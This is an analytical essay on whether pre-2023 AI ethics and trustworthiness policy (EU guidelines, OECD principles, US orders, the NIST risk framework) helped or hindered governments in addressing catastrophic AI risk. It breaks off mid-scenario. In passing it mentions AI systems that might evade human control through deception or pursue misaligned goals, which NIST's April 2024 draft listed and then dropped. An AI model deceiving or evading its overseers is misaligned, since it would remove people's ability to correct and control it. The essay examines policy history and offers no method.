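# Did pre-2023 AI ethics and trustworthiness work help or hinder governments on catastrophic AI risk?

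## Government AI policy before 2023: the documents, the bodies and their vocabulary

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a subject of government policy in its own right around 2018. Over the next four years, ministries, standards agencies and international organisations wrote ethics principles, guidelines, voluntary frameworks and, in the European Union, a draft law. Most of this work concerned software that did one job, such as matching faces, scoring loan applicants or recommending content. The worry was that such software would harm the people it was used on through discrimination, loss of privacy, and decisions that nobody could explain or appeal.

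On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that could write essays and produce working code. It ran on a general-purpose model, one that can do many tasks and that companies can build into many products. Governments had to decide what to do about such models, and soon about catastrophic AI risk, meaning the chance that AI contributes to harm on the scale of mass casualties or that humans lose control of AI systems. They started with the documents, offices and habits of the previous four years, and people disagree about whether these helped.

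### Offices, principles and an expert group, 2018–2019

The British government was among the first to build institutions. By May 2018 it had an Office for Artificial Intelligence, which straddled the business and culture departments. Its job, as Research Professional News reported in *Computer scientist to lead government's AI office* (2018), was to deliver the AI Sector Deal, a joint programme of government and industry to promote the technology. (The office has since become part of the science department's AI Policy Directorate, according to the UK government's *Office for Artificial Intelligence* page.)

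In November 2018 ministers added a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI). Most respondents to the public consultation did not want another regulator, and the UK government agreed with them in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018). It asked the centre to find gaps in regulation, settle good practice and advise ministers. The work had six themes: targeting, fairness, transparency, liability, data access, and intellectual property and ownership. None of them concerns mass casualties or loss of control, although the UK government's *AI Sector Deal* (2019) progress report does use the word "safe" in describing the centre's purpose. The centre was also small. Its chair, Roger Taylor, told a committee of the UK Parliament that it had £2.5 million for its first twelve months. Its first two large reviews covered online targeting and bias in algorithmic decisions, and CDEI's *Enabling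 trustworthy innovation to thrive in the UK* (2021) still singled out both when reviewing the centre's record.

The first step in the United States was an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on 11 February 2019, the White House's *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Most of it concerns keeping the country ahead in AI through research funding, data, computing time and fewer barriers to adoption. One short but important clause gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory, 180 days to plan the government's part in writing technical standards for "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" AI. NIST has no regulatory power, so its influence comes from measurements and guidance that companies choose to adopt.

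Two months later the European Union published the document that did most to spread the period's vocabulary. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018, with 52 members from universities, companies, trade unions and consumer groups. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group for the Commission, describes its work in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The members had six months to write a first draft and three more to revise it, and had to agree by consensus. They argued until the last hour of their last meeting over whether to mention artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical machine able to learn any intellectual task a human can.

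Their guidelines, which came out on 8 April 2019, are the clearest specimen of an ethics framing: they treat AI policy as a matter of principles such as fairness, transparency, human dignity and accountability. The text starts from fundamental rights and derives four principles from them (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, explicability). From the principles it derives seven requirements, and from the requirements a checklist of questions for developers. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page sets the requirements out:

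- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

Safety is second on the list, but in a fairly ordinary engineering sense. It means that a system should be accurate, reliable and reproducible, with a fallback plan in case something goes wrong.

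"Trustworthy AI" was the group's label for a system that met all this, officially defined as lawful, ethical and robust. The draft guidelines had drawn more than 500 comments. Many commenters complained that the draft blurred ethics into law, and some suspected "ethics-washing", the use of voluntary principles to keep binding rules away. In response, the group separated "lawful" from "ethical" and added that the guidelines were no substitute for regulation. In its second report, in June 2019, the group went further and asked the EU to consider mandatory traceability, auditing and advance oversight for systems with a significant effect on human lives, as Smuha recounts. A few weeks later Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's incoming president, promised to propose legislation within 100 days of taking office.

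The same language spread internationally that spring. On 22 May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Its five principles cover inclusive growth and well-being; the rule of law, human rights and democratic values; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. Agence Europe, in *OECD adopts recommendation on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence* (2019), reported 42 signatory countries, including the United States but not China. A month later, the leaders of the G20, which includes China, welcomed principles drawn from the OECD text.

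The recommendation is not legally binding. In 2023 and 2024 the OECD revised it to cover generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content), uses outside a system's intended purpose, and the ability of humans to override or safely retire a system that misbehaves, which suggests the 2019 version was thin in these areas.

### From principles to procedures and law, 2020–2022

Trump signed a second order on 3 December 2020, the White House's *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government* (2020). It set nine principles for civilian agencies, including that AI should be lawful, safe and secure, understandable, regularly monitored and accountable. It also required each agency to list its AI "use cases" every year, and to fix or retire any that broke the principles. The order is framed around use cases throughout. For example, an agency had to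 make sure that it applied a system only to the kinds of use its makers had trained it for.

The order did not cover research and development, AI inside common commercial products such as word processors, or defence and national security, where the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had adopted their own principles that year. The exemption for commercial products looks odd now that word processors include general-purpose models.

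Congress acted four weeks later. It passed the defence act for fiscal 2021 over Trump's veto on 1 January 2021, as *Federal AI Efforts Will Be Greatly Boosted by 2021 NDAA* explains, and the act contained a good deal of AI policy that had nothing to do with defence. One provision, now in the U.S. Code, gave NIST two years to work up a voluntary "risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems". Risk management means the organised work of identifying, measuring, prioritising and reducing possible harms. Congress asked NIST to define a dozen aspects of trustworthiness for the purpose, from explainability to interpretability, with safety sitting between transparency and privacy. It authorised $64 million for NIST's work on AI standards in the first year, rising to $93.7 million in the fifth. (To authorise money is to permit it; Congress appropriates it separately.)

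The law and the two orders influenced one another. NIST later incorporated the nine principles of December 2020 into its framework, according to its *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions*. The framework remains voluntary even for federal agencies, so Representative Ted Lieu's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2026* (2026), would require them to use it.

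The EU attempted a general law on AI, which the European Commission proposed on 21 April 2021. The Commission's press release *Europe fit for the Digital Age* (2021) called the proposal the "first-ever legal framework on AI". The proposal aimed to make Europe the global hub for trustworthy AI. It was an example of use-based regulation, in which rules depend on what people use an AI system for, not on what the underlying model can do. A summary of the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) describes it as addressing the risks of "specific uses of AI", which it sorted into four levels.

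The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act sorted AI uses by risk. It would ban unacceptable uses, such as "social scoring" by governments (eucrim, *Commission Proposes Artificial Intelligence Act*). High-risk uses would have to meet detailed requirements. The Notaries of Europe's *Proposal for a Regulation on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) mentions the marking of exam papers, credit assessment and the administration of justice. Less risky systems, such as chatbots, would only have to meet some transparency requirements, and all others would face no new requirements.

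A system's place on this scale depended mostly on its intended purpose, the use its provider specifies for it. EU law already treated products like toys and medical devices this way. The transparency rules, reproduced in a working paper of the Council of the European Union, reflected the concerns of 2021. They covered systems that generate or manipulate "image, audio or video content", but this list left out text. EU legislators heavily reworked the proposal before adopting it in 2024.

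The last American document of this period was the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. It was published in October 2022, according to The Fashion Law's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Tracker*, about eight weeks before ChatGPT. It listed five protections for the public: safe and effective systems, freedom from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and a human alternative for people who want to opt out. It had no legal force. Like the EU guidelines, it framed AI as a matter of ethics, but it used the American language of civil rights.

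### Why the use of a system seemed the natural unit of risk

Ethics framing, trustworthy AI, risk management and use-based regulation are easy to confuse because the same documents often contain several of them. Each would apply differently to a bank that wants software to decide who gets a loan.

Under an ethics framing, the bank considers whether the software would treat applicants fairly, but has to work out for itself how to act on that principle. Trustworthy AI turns principles into qualities that can be checked, so an assessor would ask whether the bank had documented the system, tested it for bias and given a human the power to overrule it. Risk management is a procedure in which staff identify whom the software could hurt, measure how likely and how bad the harm would be, and then reduce it, accept it or drop the project. Use-based regulation is law, and the only one of the four that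 can force the bank to act. Credit assessment is on the high-risk list, so the bank has legal duties regardless of its own commitment to fairness.

The loan example is close to what officials had in mind. In *Trustworthy AI*, her 2022 testimony to a House subcommittee, Elham Tabassi said NIST had chosen credit underwriting for a planned trial project on bias. Tabassi led the agency's AI programme and the writing of its framework. She told TIME that she had pitched the programme as going "from principles to practice", and said she worked by degrees of risk because no single rule suits every case. Her usual illustration, which she calls "a very bad example", is facial recognition. People use it to unlock their phones, and police use much the same technique to identify suspects. If the phone fails, its owner types in a code, but a failure in the police system may lead to an innocent person's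 arrest. A single level of risk for facial recognition would therefore be wrong for one of these uses.

This example shows why it was reasonable for policymakers in both Washington and Brussels to focus on how AI is used, though they did so differently. The Commission wrote a list of uses into law. NIST wrote a procedure that an organisation can apply to any system, which Tabassi later described to Congress as "use-case agnostic" in her testimony, *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*. NIST still considered context important, but left each organisation to determine it.

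The reasoning assumes that each system has a particular use. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, nearly eleven months before the Commission's proposal, was a prominent counterexample. This language model had 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and could translate, answer questions, do simple sums and write passable prose. It did not need retraining for each task; a user typed an instruction or a few examples. In August 2021 a large group of Stanford researchers named such systems "foundation models" because developers would build many applications on each one. By then programmers were trying out an assistant based on a descendant of GPT-3, and public image generators followed in 2022. Specialists therefore knew about general-purpose models well before ChatGPT made them common knowledge, although the early models were unreliable and their commercial importance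 was far from obvious.

A general-purpose model is hard to classify by its intended use, because the same model may draft a wedding speech and screen job applicants. Classifying by intended use works even less well for catastrophic risk. If a model can give real help to someone building a biological weapon, the danger comes from what the model can do, and the purpose its maker declares does little to reduce it.

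NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is best counted as the last piece of pre-2023 work, although it came out on 26 January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT. NIST had published a concept paper in December 2021 and full drafts in March and August 2022, so the framework's structure was in place before ChatGPT's release. Federal News Network reported the framework as the latest in a series of federal policies on AI. *Five Takeaways from the NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (Newman, 2023), however, discussed it with ChatGPT in mind.

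Some argue that pre-2023 AI ethics and trustworthiness work helped governments on catastrophic AI risk, because it gave them an existing channel for policy and lent that policy the legitimacy of established institutions. Others argue that it hindered them by diluting concern about catastrophe, locking lawmakers into thinking about AI in terms of its uses, and delaying their attention to general-purpose models.

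## The two claims, premise by premise, and what could test them

Both claims are causal, and each depends on several premises, some of which could be true while others are false. For example, a government could have had an agreed vocabulary that nobody used after ChatGPT's release, or it could have written its rules around uses of AI and then changed them without much trouble.

Anyone who says the earlier work helped is committed to roughly this:

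- By late 2022 officials shared a vocabulary for AI policy.
- Standards bodies had working procedures for writing guidance on AI.
- The vocabulary and procedures could carry catastrophic risk as well as bias or privacy.
- Using them made the new policy come faster, or made it more acceptable, than it would otherwise have been.

The vocabulary and procedures existed, but it is less obvious whether they could be used for catastrophic risk. In *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) drafted text on catastrophic risk for NIST to put into its framework. They wanted each piece to be usable by companies, fit ordinary corporate risk management and match existing standards. To rate the size of a harm, they took a scale NIST already used and added factors that could make the consequences catastrophic for society. So outsiders could write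 suitable text, but Barrett and colleagues judged that NIST had treated catastrophic risk more as a challenge than as a subject for detailed guidance. They also assumed NIST might lack the resources to write that guidance itself.

The hindered claim needs a different set of premises:

- Companies and ethicists kept catastrophic risk out of official texts, or cut it down to a mention.
- Lawmakers tied rules to the uses of AI systems.
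- Ethics work took up attention that officials would otherwise have given to catastrophic risk.
- Policy on catastrophic risk came later, or weaker, than it would have without the ethics work.

The premise about uses is the easiest to establish, at least for the EU. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) confirms that the EU's 2021 proposal based its rules on intended purpose. The premise about attention is much harder to establish because it assumes that officials have a fixed amount of it, whereas ethics work might have drawn new people into AI policy who later turned to catastrophic risk.

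Stix and Maas (2021) made a general version of both claims in *Bridging the Gap*, almost two years before ChatGPT, so neither claim is just hindsight. Charlotte Stix was then coordinator of the EU's expert group, and Matthijs Maas worked at a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. They called existing regulatory initiatives "the second-best tools for rapidly confronting new AI challenges" and argued that, despite their pitfalls, using them was often better than waiting for new policy. They also warned that the field was becoming more rigid, and that particular framings of AI could "lock in a range of path-dependencies". They proposed that people worried about near-term and long-term harms cooperate on shared projects without settling their disagreements.

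As their paper suggests, the two claims are compatible, because a framework can speed up one step of policymaking and narrow another. A legislature that already has a bill saves the time needed to draft and propose one, but it inherits the bill's definitions and categories.

### How early choices become expensive to change

Political scientists have a theory for this, called path dependence. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, Pierson (2000) uses the term to mean that each step along a path makes another step in the same direction more likely, because switching to a once-plausible alternative keeps getting harder. This is a narrower claim than that history matters.

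Pierson illustrates this with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. After a single draw, the odds are two to one in favour of the colour drawn. The mix eventually settles at a stable proportion, which could be anything from almost all red to almost all black and depends mostly on the early draws.

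Pierson takes four sources of this effect from the economist Brian Arthur, and all of them plausibly apply to a risk-management framework:

- **Set-up costs:** NIST had already spent time on workshops and drafts.
- **Learning:** staff and companies get better at a procedure by using it.
- **Coordination:** a procedure is worth more to a company when its customers and regulators use it too.
- **Expectations:** companies adopt what they think others will adopt. (Barrett and colleagues thought insurers and courts might come to expect the use of NIST's guidance.)

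These effects support both claims. Because NIST had already done the set-up work, using the framework for a new problem took less effort than starting a different one. Pierson adds a fifth consideration that mostly favours the hindered claim. People in complicated political settings tend to absorb information that fits their existing "mental maps" and filter out the rest. Officials who had spent four years asking what an AI system was for might well have kept asking that about a general-purpose model.

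Pierson also discusses an objection by the economists Liebowitz and Margolis, who argue that if people chose as well as they could with the information they had, the mistake was unavoidable and nobody should call the result inefficient. Pierson replies that we still need such cases to explain why events went as they did. I think both points are right, and they separate two meanings of "hindered". The Commission's 2021 design could have slowed later policy without being a blunder, though it looks more like one if GPT-3 should have been warning enough.

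Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, describe what happens when people want to change rules that others defend. They distinguish four modes of change:

- Displacement removes the old rules and brings in new ones.
- Layering attaches new rules to the old ones, or sets them alongside.
- Drift leaves the rules alone while the world changes around them, so that their effect changes.
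- Conversion keeps the wording and puts it to a new purpose.

Layering is most likely where the old rules leave little room for interpretation and have defenders who can block their removal. For example, Social Democrats across Europe stopped conservatives from dismantling public pensions, but could not stop them from adding voluntary private ones. Small additions like these can together produce a large change.

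The EU AI Act looks like layering, because lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models late in the negotiations and kept the use-based tiers (*Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). It would have been drift if they had left the 2021 text unchanged while such models spread. NIST's framework is a better candidate for conversion, because voluntary guidance leaves its users a lot of discretion.

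Layering alone does not show whether the old rules helped. If legislators wanted to replace the use-based design and could not, that design narrowed the result. If they were content to add a chapter to a bill already in progress, the existing bill probably saved them time. To tell which happened, we would need to know whether anybody seriously proposed a replacement and, if so, why it failed.

### Four outcomes, which can point in different directions

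"Help" can mean that policy came sooner, covered general-purpose models, had binding force, or survived a change of government. The EU Act and the NIST framework differ greatly on these measures.

| Outcome | EU AI Act | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Duties for general-purpose models applied 32 months after ChatGPT's release | Came out eight weeks after ChatGPT's release |
| Coverage of general-purpose models | Separate rules, which lawmakers added late | Open to any AI system, but without tailored guidance in the first version |
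| Binding force | Binding law | Voluntary |
| Survival | Still law after the 2024 European elections, with some duties postponed | Still in place after the 2025 change of president |

According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), the EU's duties for general-purpose models, a late addition to the original proposal, have applied since 2 August 2025. The main duties for high-risk uses, the core of that proposal, were due to follow a year later, but legislators postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. This order counts against any simple account in which use-based rules delayed everything else, but it does not show whether the general-purpose rules are weaker than they might have been.

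Policy made through a slow, voluntary channel can outlast policy made through a fast, binding one, which is easy to overlook. President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI went further on powerful models than NIST's framework did, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. The framework, which Congress had ordered, remained.

### Three governments in November 2022

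Judging whether the ethics work helped or hindered governments requires a comparison. Fearon (1991) argues in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* that, without experiments, researchers can make such a comparison only by finding real cases in which the supposed cause was absent or by imagining one.

This comparison has only three real cases (the EU, the United States and Britain) for five candidate causes (the ethics work and the four rivals below). Fearon counts degrees of freedom as the number of cases, minus the number of explanatory variables, minus one, which gives minus three here. The real cases cannot separate the causes by themselves, so the comparison also has to use imagined cases.

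Suppose three governments face ChatGPT in November 2022. The first, the newcomer, has no AI policy. The second, the ethics government, has spent four years doing what the EU, the United States and Britain actually did. The third, the catastrophe government, has spent those years working on the risks of mass-casualty misuse and loss of control.

The ethics government should move faster than the newcomer because it has staff, contacts in companies, and perhaps a draft law to amend. The newcomer's one advantage is that it has no categories to undo, so it could write its rules around models from the start. The ethics government looks badly prepared compared with the catastrophe government, because it has few people who can test a model for dangerous capabilities and no agreed idea of which models to worry about. But the catastrophe government might have spent 2019 preparing for the wrong kind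 of system, and might have little public support for its rules.

People who say "helped" therefore tend to compare the ethics government with the newcomer, while people who say "hindered" tend to compare it with the catastrophe government. They could agree on every fact about the ethics government and still disagree. *Contrasts, Counterfactuals, and Causes*, an article on the Cuban missile crisis, proposes defining a cause as one event rather than another leading to one outcome rather than another. On that definition, "the ethics work delayed policy" is incomplete until someone states the alternatives.

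Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, gives rules for avoiding "counterfactuals of convenience", which people choose to support a conclusion they already hold. The imagined world should differ from the real one by a small and plausible change, and everything else assumed about it should be consistent with that change. The analyst should also ask whether later events would have pushed history back onto its old course.

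The catastrophe government fits these rules poorly. It is hard to name a government that came close to making that choice in 2018. Ministers would have needed a reason to make it, such as more alarming models or a much stronger lobby of worried scientists, and that reason could have sped up policy regardless of how they spent the four years. Levy gives a similar example from economic history. Robert Fogel estimated how the American economy would have grown without railways, assuming that cars would have replaced them. Jon Elster objected that a society with the technology for cars could also have built railways.

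The newcomer has a different problem, because it probably would not have stayed a newcomer. Stix and Maas point out that scandals over discrimination and surveillance had already forced policy changes, including a retreat from a discriminatory algorithm in British visa decisions. The next scandal would likely have pushed a government without an AI policy in 2018 into ethics work.

A fairer comparison changes much less, for example by assuming that the EU's expert group had kept a full section on long-term risk, or that NIST had had the staff to write detailed guidance on catastrophes. Both options were available at the time. The likely effects are smaller, perhaps months of delay or a missing chapter, but evidence can bear on them. The stronger version of the hindered claim, that governments lost four years, depends on the comparison with the catastrophe government and is much harder to support.

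### Other things that changed policy at the same time

Four other causes could have produced the same policies, the most obvious being the shock of ChatGPT. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) describes a decade of voluntary "AI ethics", followed by a sudden sense of urgency when millions of people tried the chatbot. The shock cannot explain anything governments had begun before November 2022. It also reached every government at about the same time, so it cannot by itself explain why they responded differently.

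Company lobbying is harder to separate from the effect of the ethics work, because it may have shaped that work too. If companies favoured voluntary principles to avoid binding rules, as critics of the EU guidelines suspected, they might have weakened any policy on catastrophic risk even without ethics documents. Position papers, meeting records and proposed amendments can show whether a company asked for a change before officials made it.

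Expert networks matter because someone has to use a channel for it to have any effect. Stix and Maas cite scientists who opposed anti-missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s, agreed on concrete goals, won over officials and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting such systems. Barrett and colleagues were a small network of this sort. If their text had reached NIST's framework, they and the framework would share the credit.

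The remaining alternative explanation is that the policies came from national security staff, who had their own offices, legal powers and AI principles. Biden's 2023 order, for instance, used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make developers of the most powerful models report to the government. The ethics work deserves less credit for policies that used powers like these.

### How far to trust what participants say afterwards

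Much of the evidence on motives comes from participants' later accounts. Davies, in *Spies as Informants*, developed rules for such testimony while interviewing 13 former officers of Britain's Secret Intelligence Service, where documents were scarce. Davies asks whether the account is first-hand, how much access the speaker had, and how well the speaker's other recollections match the available sources. A point that rests on interviews alone needs at least two independent witnesses. Where testimony and written records conflict, the records usually take precedence.

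Those records also have faults. Davies notes that committee minutes often leave out the argument and record only what the members could agree on, and that official papers can be self-justifying. So if a final text doesn't mention catastrophic risk, that is weak evidence that nobody raised it. Earlier drafts and comments are better evidence because they show what was left out.

Widner, in *Descriptive Accuracy in Interview-Based Case Studies*, gives more attention to motive. Statements against the speaker's interests deserve more belief, and a view that changed around the time of a promotion deserves some suspicion. In AI policy, the obvious check is the speaker's present employer. Somebody who now works on frontier models has a reason to remember the pre-2023 ethics work as a distraction, while somebody still at a standards agency has a reason to remember it as a foundation. Widner does not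 automatically prefer insiders, since a person who joined late may have less reputation at stake and see more clearly.

Hindsight can distort even honest testimony. Levy cites evidence that once people know how something turned out, they think it was more likely all along. A participant who says in 2025 that general-purpose models were obviously coming may sincerely believe it, but an email or a submission from 2020 would be much better evidence. By the same standard, Stix and Maas's warning about lock-in carries extra weight because they published it three months before the Commission's proposal.

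## The NIST risk framework as a channel for catastrophic risk

The claim that the earlier work helped assumes that a vocabulary built for bias and privacy also works for catastrophic risk. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is the best test of this assumption because NIST drafted it publicly. NIST asked for comments four times between July 2021 and September 2022, and people worried about catastrophic risk responded each time, so we can compare their requests with what NIST published.

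### How the framework works

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as a combination of an event's likelihood and the size of its consequences. NIST gives no formula, but many organisations multiply the two, which works poorly for rare disasters. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of an accident that kills ten million people comes out at ten expected deaths a year, about the same as a near-certain fault that kills ten. A company that ranks its problems by this number would treat the two alike. A company that finds the one-in-a-million figure too uncertain to write down might leave the accident off its list.

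NIST then lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. The system should be valid and reliable, meaning that it does its job accurately and consistently, which is the base for the other six. It should also be safe; secure against attack and able to recover from one; accountable and transparent; explainable to its users and overseers; protective of privacy; and fair, with harmful bias managed. NIST takes its definition of "safe" from an international standard, which says that under defined conditions the system must not endanger life, health, property or the environment. That definition suits a factory robot better than a chatbot that someone might use to plan a murder, and NIST puts deliberate misuse under security and resilience instead.

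The work itself falls under four functions:

- **Govern:** the organisation writes its policies, trains its staff and makes named people responsible.
- **Map:** staff describe the system and its setting, and list whom it could help or harm.
- **Measure:** staff test the system and track the risks they have listed.
- **Manage:** managers rank the risks, respond to them and plan for incidents.

These divide into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, each a sentence or two describing a result the organisation should achieve. An organisation can adopt all of them or only a few.

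The framework's effect then depends almost entirely on risk tolerance, which is how much risk an organisation is ready to bear to reach its goals. NIST does not set this tolerance. Laws or industry standards sometimes do, and where they don't, NIST asks the organisation to define its own "reasonable" tolerance. NIST also concedes that the framework may not be ready for use where nobody has settled on a tolerance. In January 2023 no American law set a limit on how much help a chatbot could give with a biological weapon, so the developer had to decide.

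### How the word "catastrophic" got in, dropped out and came back

Brown (2021) responded to NIST's first request for comments by asking it to address "catastrophic or even existential risks to society". Brown handled government affairs at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, and wanted the framework to stress the combined risk from unlikely but very harmful effects. Brown also wanted it to consider the alignment of more powerful systems, meaning whether they pursue the goals their designers intended.

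NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (December 2021) has a passage that follows Brown's comment almost word for word. Both stress the need to manage the combined risk from "low probability, high consequence effects" of AI. NIST kept the part about alignment, but changed "catastrophic or even existential risks" to "costly outcomes or catastrophic risks" and dropped a reference to "general" AI systems.

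This is very direct evidence of a channel. An advocacy group sent its concern to a standards agency through an ordinary comment form, and a few months later the agency put it in an official paper. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Response to NIST Concept Paper* (2022) called the passage an important step to "mainstream these ideas". The *Response to NIST AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk strongly agreed with the passage.

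The initial draft of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (March 2022) omits the earlier passage on catastrophe and alignment. It has general language about risks that are improbable in the short term, and a useful sentence on whether systems with unacceptable risks should be built at all.

Several groups asked NIST to restore the passage on catastrophic risk. Schuett and Anderljung (2022), in *Comments on the Initial Draft of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, called the discussion of catastrophic risks to society the most important thing missing. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research non-profit in Oxford, and pointed out that NIST's 2012 guide to assessing information-security risk already has a rating scale that includes "catastrophic adverse effects", so accepting the word for AI would be ordinary NIST practice. The Future of Life Institute also wanted the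 passage restored, and asked for clear guidance on when an organisation should stop developing a system or refrain from deploying it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *NIST's Artificial Intelligence Framework Should Address Low-Probability, High-Impact Risks* (2022) gave the COVID-19 pandemic as its example of what happens when people fail to prepare for unlikely events.

Barrett and colleagues at Berkeley went furthest, because they wrote text that NIST could use. They adapted NIST's own severity scale and drafted guidance on finding unintended uses and misuses of a system, protecting human rights, and reporting risk factors. They argued that catastrophic risk and fairness should be addressed together, since disasters usually harm disadvantaged people most. For work that would take longer, they proposed a separate supplement, or "profile", for the most advanced general-purpose AI.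 They published this in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release.

The second draft of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, released on 18 August 2022, added a passage advising that development and deployment should stop where catastrophic risks are present. The passage can't be credited to any single commenter, because NIST's own concept paper had already listed stopping development among the decisions a company might reach, and the initial draft had raised the question of whether some systems should exist. Advocates had pressed for the word "catastrophic" and for a rule about stopping, and the new passage combined the two, but the second draft did not restore the sentence on alignment.

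In September the same four Berkeley researchers, with their colleague Mark Nitzberg, urged NIST to keep the passage. UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022) also proposed small corrections, several of which appear in the final text. For example, they pointed out that a line about demonstrating that the "deployed product" is safe could imply that testing might wait until after release; version 1.0 refers to the system "to be deployed". They asked NIST to add abuse and misuse to a phrase about adversarial use, and NIST did. A sentence on tracking emergent risks (ones that appear as a system develops or spreads) opens with their exact words. Other people may have asked for some of the same changes, but the Berkeley group clearly influenced NIST's wording.

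NIST kept the stopping passage, with edits:

| | Second draft, August 2022 | Version 1.0, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Where it stands | Under risk tolerance | Under risk prioritisation |
| Cases it covers | "In some cases" | "In cases" |
| Trigger | "the highest risk" | "unacceptable negative risk levels" |
| Examples | Imminent negative impacts, severe harms already occurring, catastrophic risks | The same, except that the impacts must be "significant" and "such as" leaves the list open |
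| When work can restart | Once the company has "sufficiently mitigated" the risks | Once it has "sufficiently managed" them |

Most of these edits make the passage firmer. Dropping "some" makes it harder for a company to claim an exception, and the new trigger makes catastrophic risk an example of unacceptable risk, whatever tolerance the company has set. The last edit loosens the passage, because mitigating a risk means reducing it, while NIST's list of ways to manage a risk also includes transferring it to someone else and accepting it.

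The move from one heading to the other may have been only editorial. Chris McClean of Avanade, a consultancy, had commented on the second draft that prioritisation follows from measuring risk and has little to do with tolerance.

More importantly, the passage appears in the introductory part of the document, among the general challenges of managing AI risk. None of the 72 subcategories, which a compliance team would work through, contains the word "catastrophic". So the advocates got an unusually strong sentence into the framework, but almost nothing that would help a company act on it.

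### From ChatGPT to the Generative AI Profile

Elham Tabassi, who led the writing of the framework, told TIME in 2023 that the first question NIST got was whether the framework applied to ChatGPT and generative AI. NIST said it did, and that June it launched a public working group on generative AI. The group worked on pre-release testing (including red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave), labels for AI-made content, governance, and incident reporting.

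Tabassi is a first-hand witness, but she has a reason to present the framework as a good foundation, and she misdated the March 2023 release of OpenAI's GPT-4 by a month. The documents still support the substance of her account. Version 1.0 of the framework already allowed for "cross-sectoral" profiles on technologies that many industries share, with large language models as one example, so NIST could start on generative AI without a new mandate or structure. This is the clearest case in the United States of the earlier work saving time.

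President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 then used the same structure. It gave NIST 270 days to write a companion to the framework for generative AI, and told it to start work on testing AI capabilities that could cause harm, for example in cybersecurity and biosecurity. NIST again asked for public comments, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, replied with *CDT Comments to NIST* (2024). The group had just joined the consortium around the AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body within NIST, so people who had come to AI through civil rights were now commenting on the same assignment as people who had come to it through biosecurity.

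NIST published the Generative AI Profile on 26 July 2024, the last day of its 270-day deadline. The profile describes twelve risks and suggests a little over 200 actions, grouped under the framework's four functions. One of the twelve risks is easier access to information or capabilities for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. NIST cited research in which language models gave would-be attackers little more than a search engine would, and it called for continued monitoring, including of specialised AI tools for designing biological molecules.

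The suggested actions are more concrete than anything in the 2023 framework. Before developing a highly capable model, a company should plan how to test it periodically for dangerous weapons and cyber capabilities and how to respond to the results. It should also set minimum thresholds for approving a release and plan how to halt a system whose risk is unacceptable. The stopping passage from 2023 reappears with "catastrophic risks are present" changed to "large-scale risks could occur". "Large-scale" is blander than "catastrophic", but the new wording covers more, because a company can no longer object that the danger hasn't arrived yet.

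The Profile covers loss of control much less well. Biden's order defined the models of most concern partly by whether they could evade human control through deception, but the Profile has no such category. The nearest is "Human-AI Configuration", which concerns people who trust a system too much or grow emotionally attached to it. A public draft in April 2024 listed misaligned goals and deceptive behaviour by AI systems under that heading, but NIST removed them from the final version. The Profile says it covers risks with existing empirical evidence and leaves out speculative ones that more advanced systems might pose. This rule favours harms that have already happened and would exclude almost any catastrophe until quite late, though it is defensible for a standards agency, whose guidance companies are supposed to be able to test.

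### A model that might help someone make a pathogen

Suppose a company has trained a general-purpose assistant, and early tests suggest that it is good at explaining how to grow and modify dangerous viruses. The company decides to follow the 2023 framework in full.

Under Govern, NIST says executives should take responsibility for decisions about the system's risks and staff should have clear roles. The company should also have arrangements for testing, spotting incidents and sharing information. The amount of effort should match the company's risk tolerance, which the company chooses itself. NIST does not say who inside the company may block a release.

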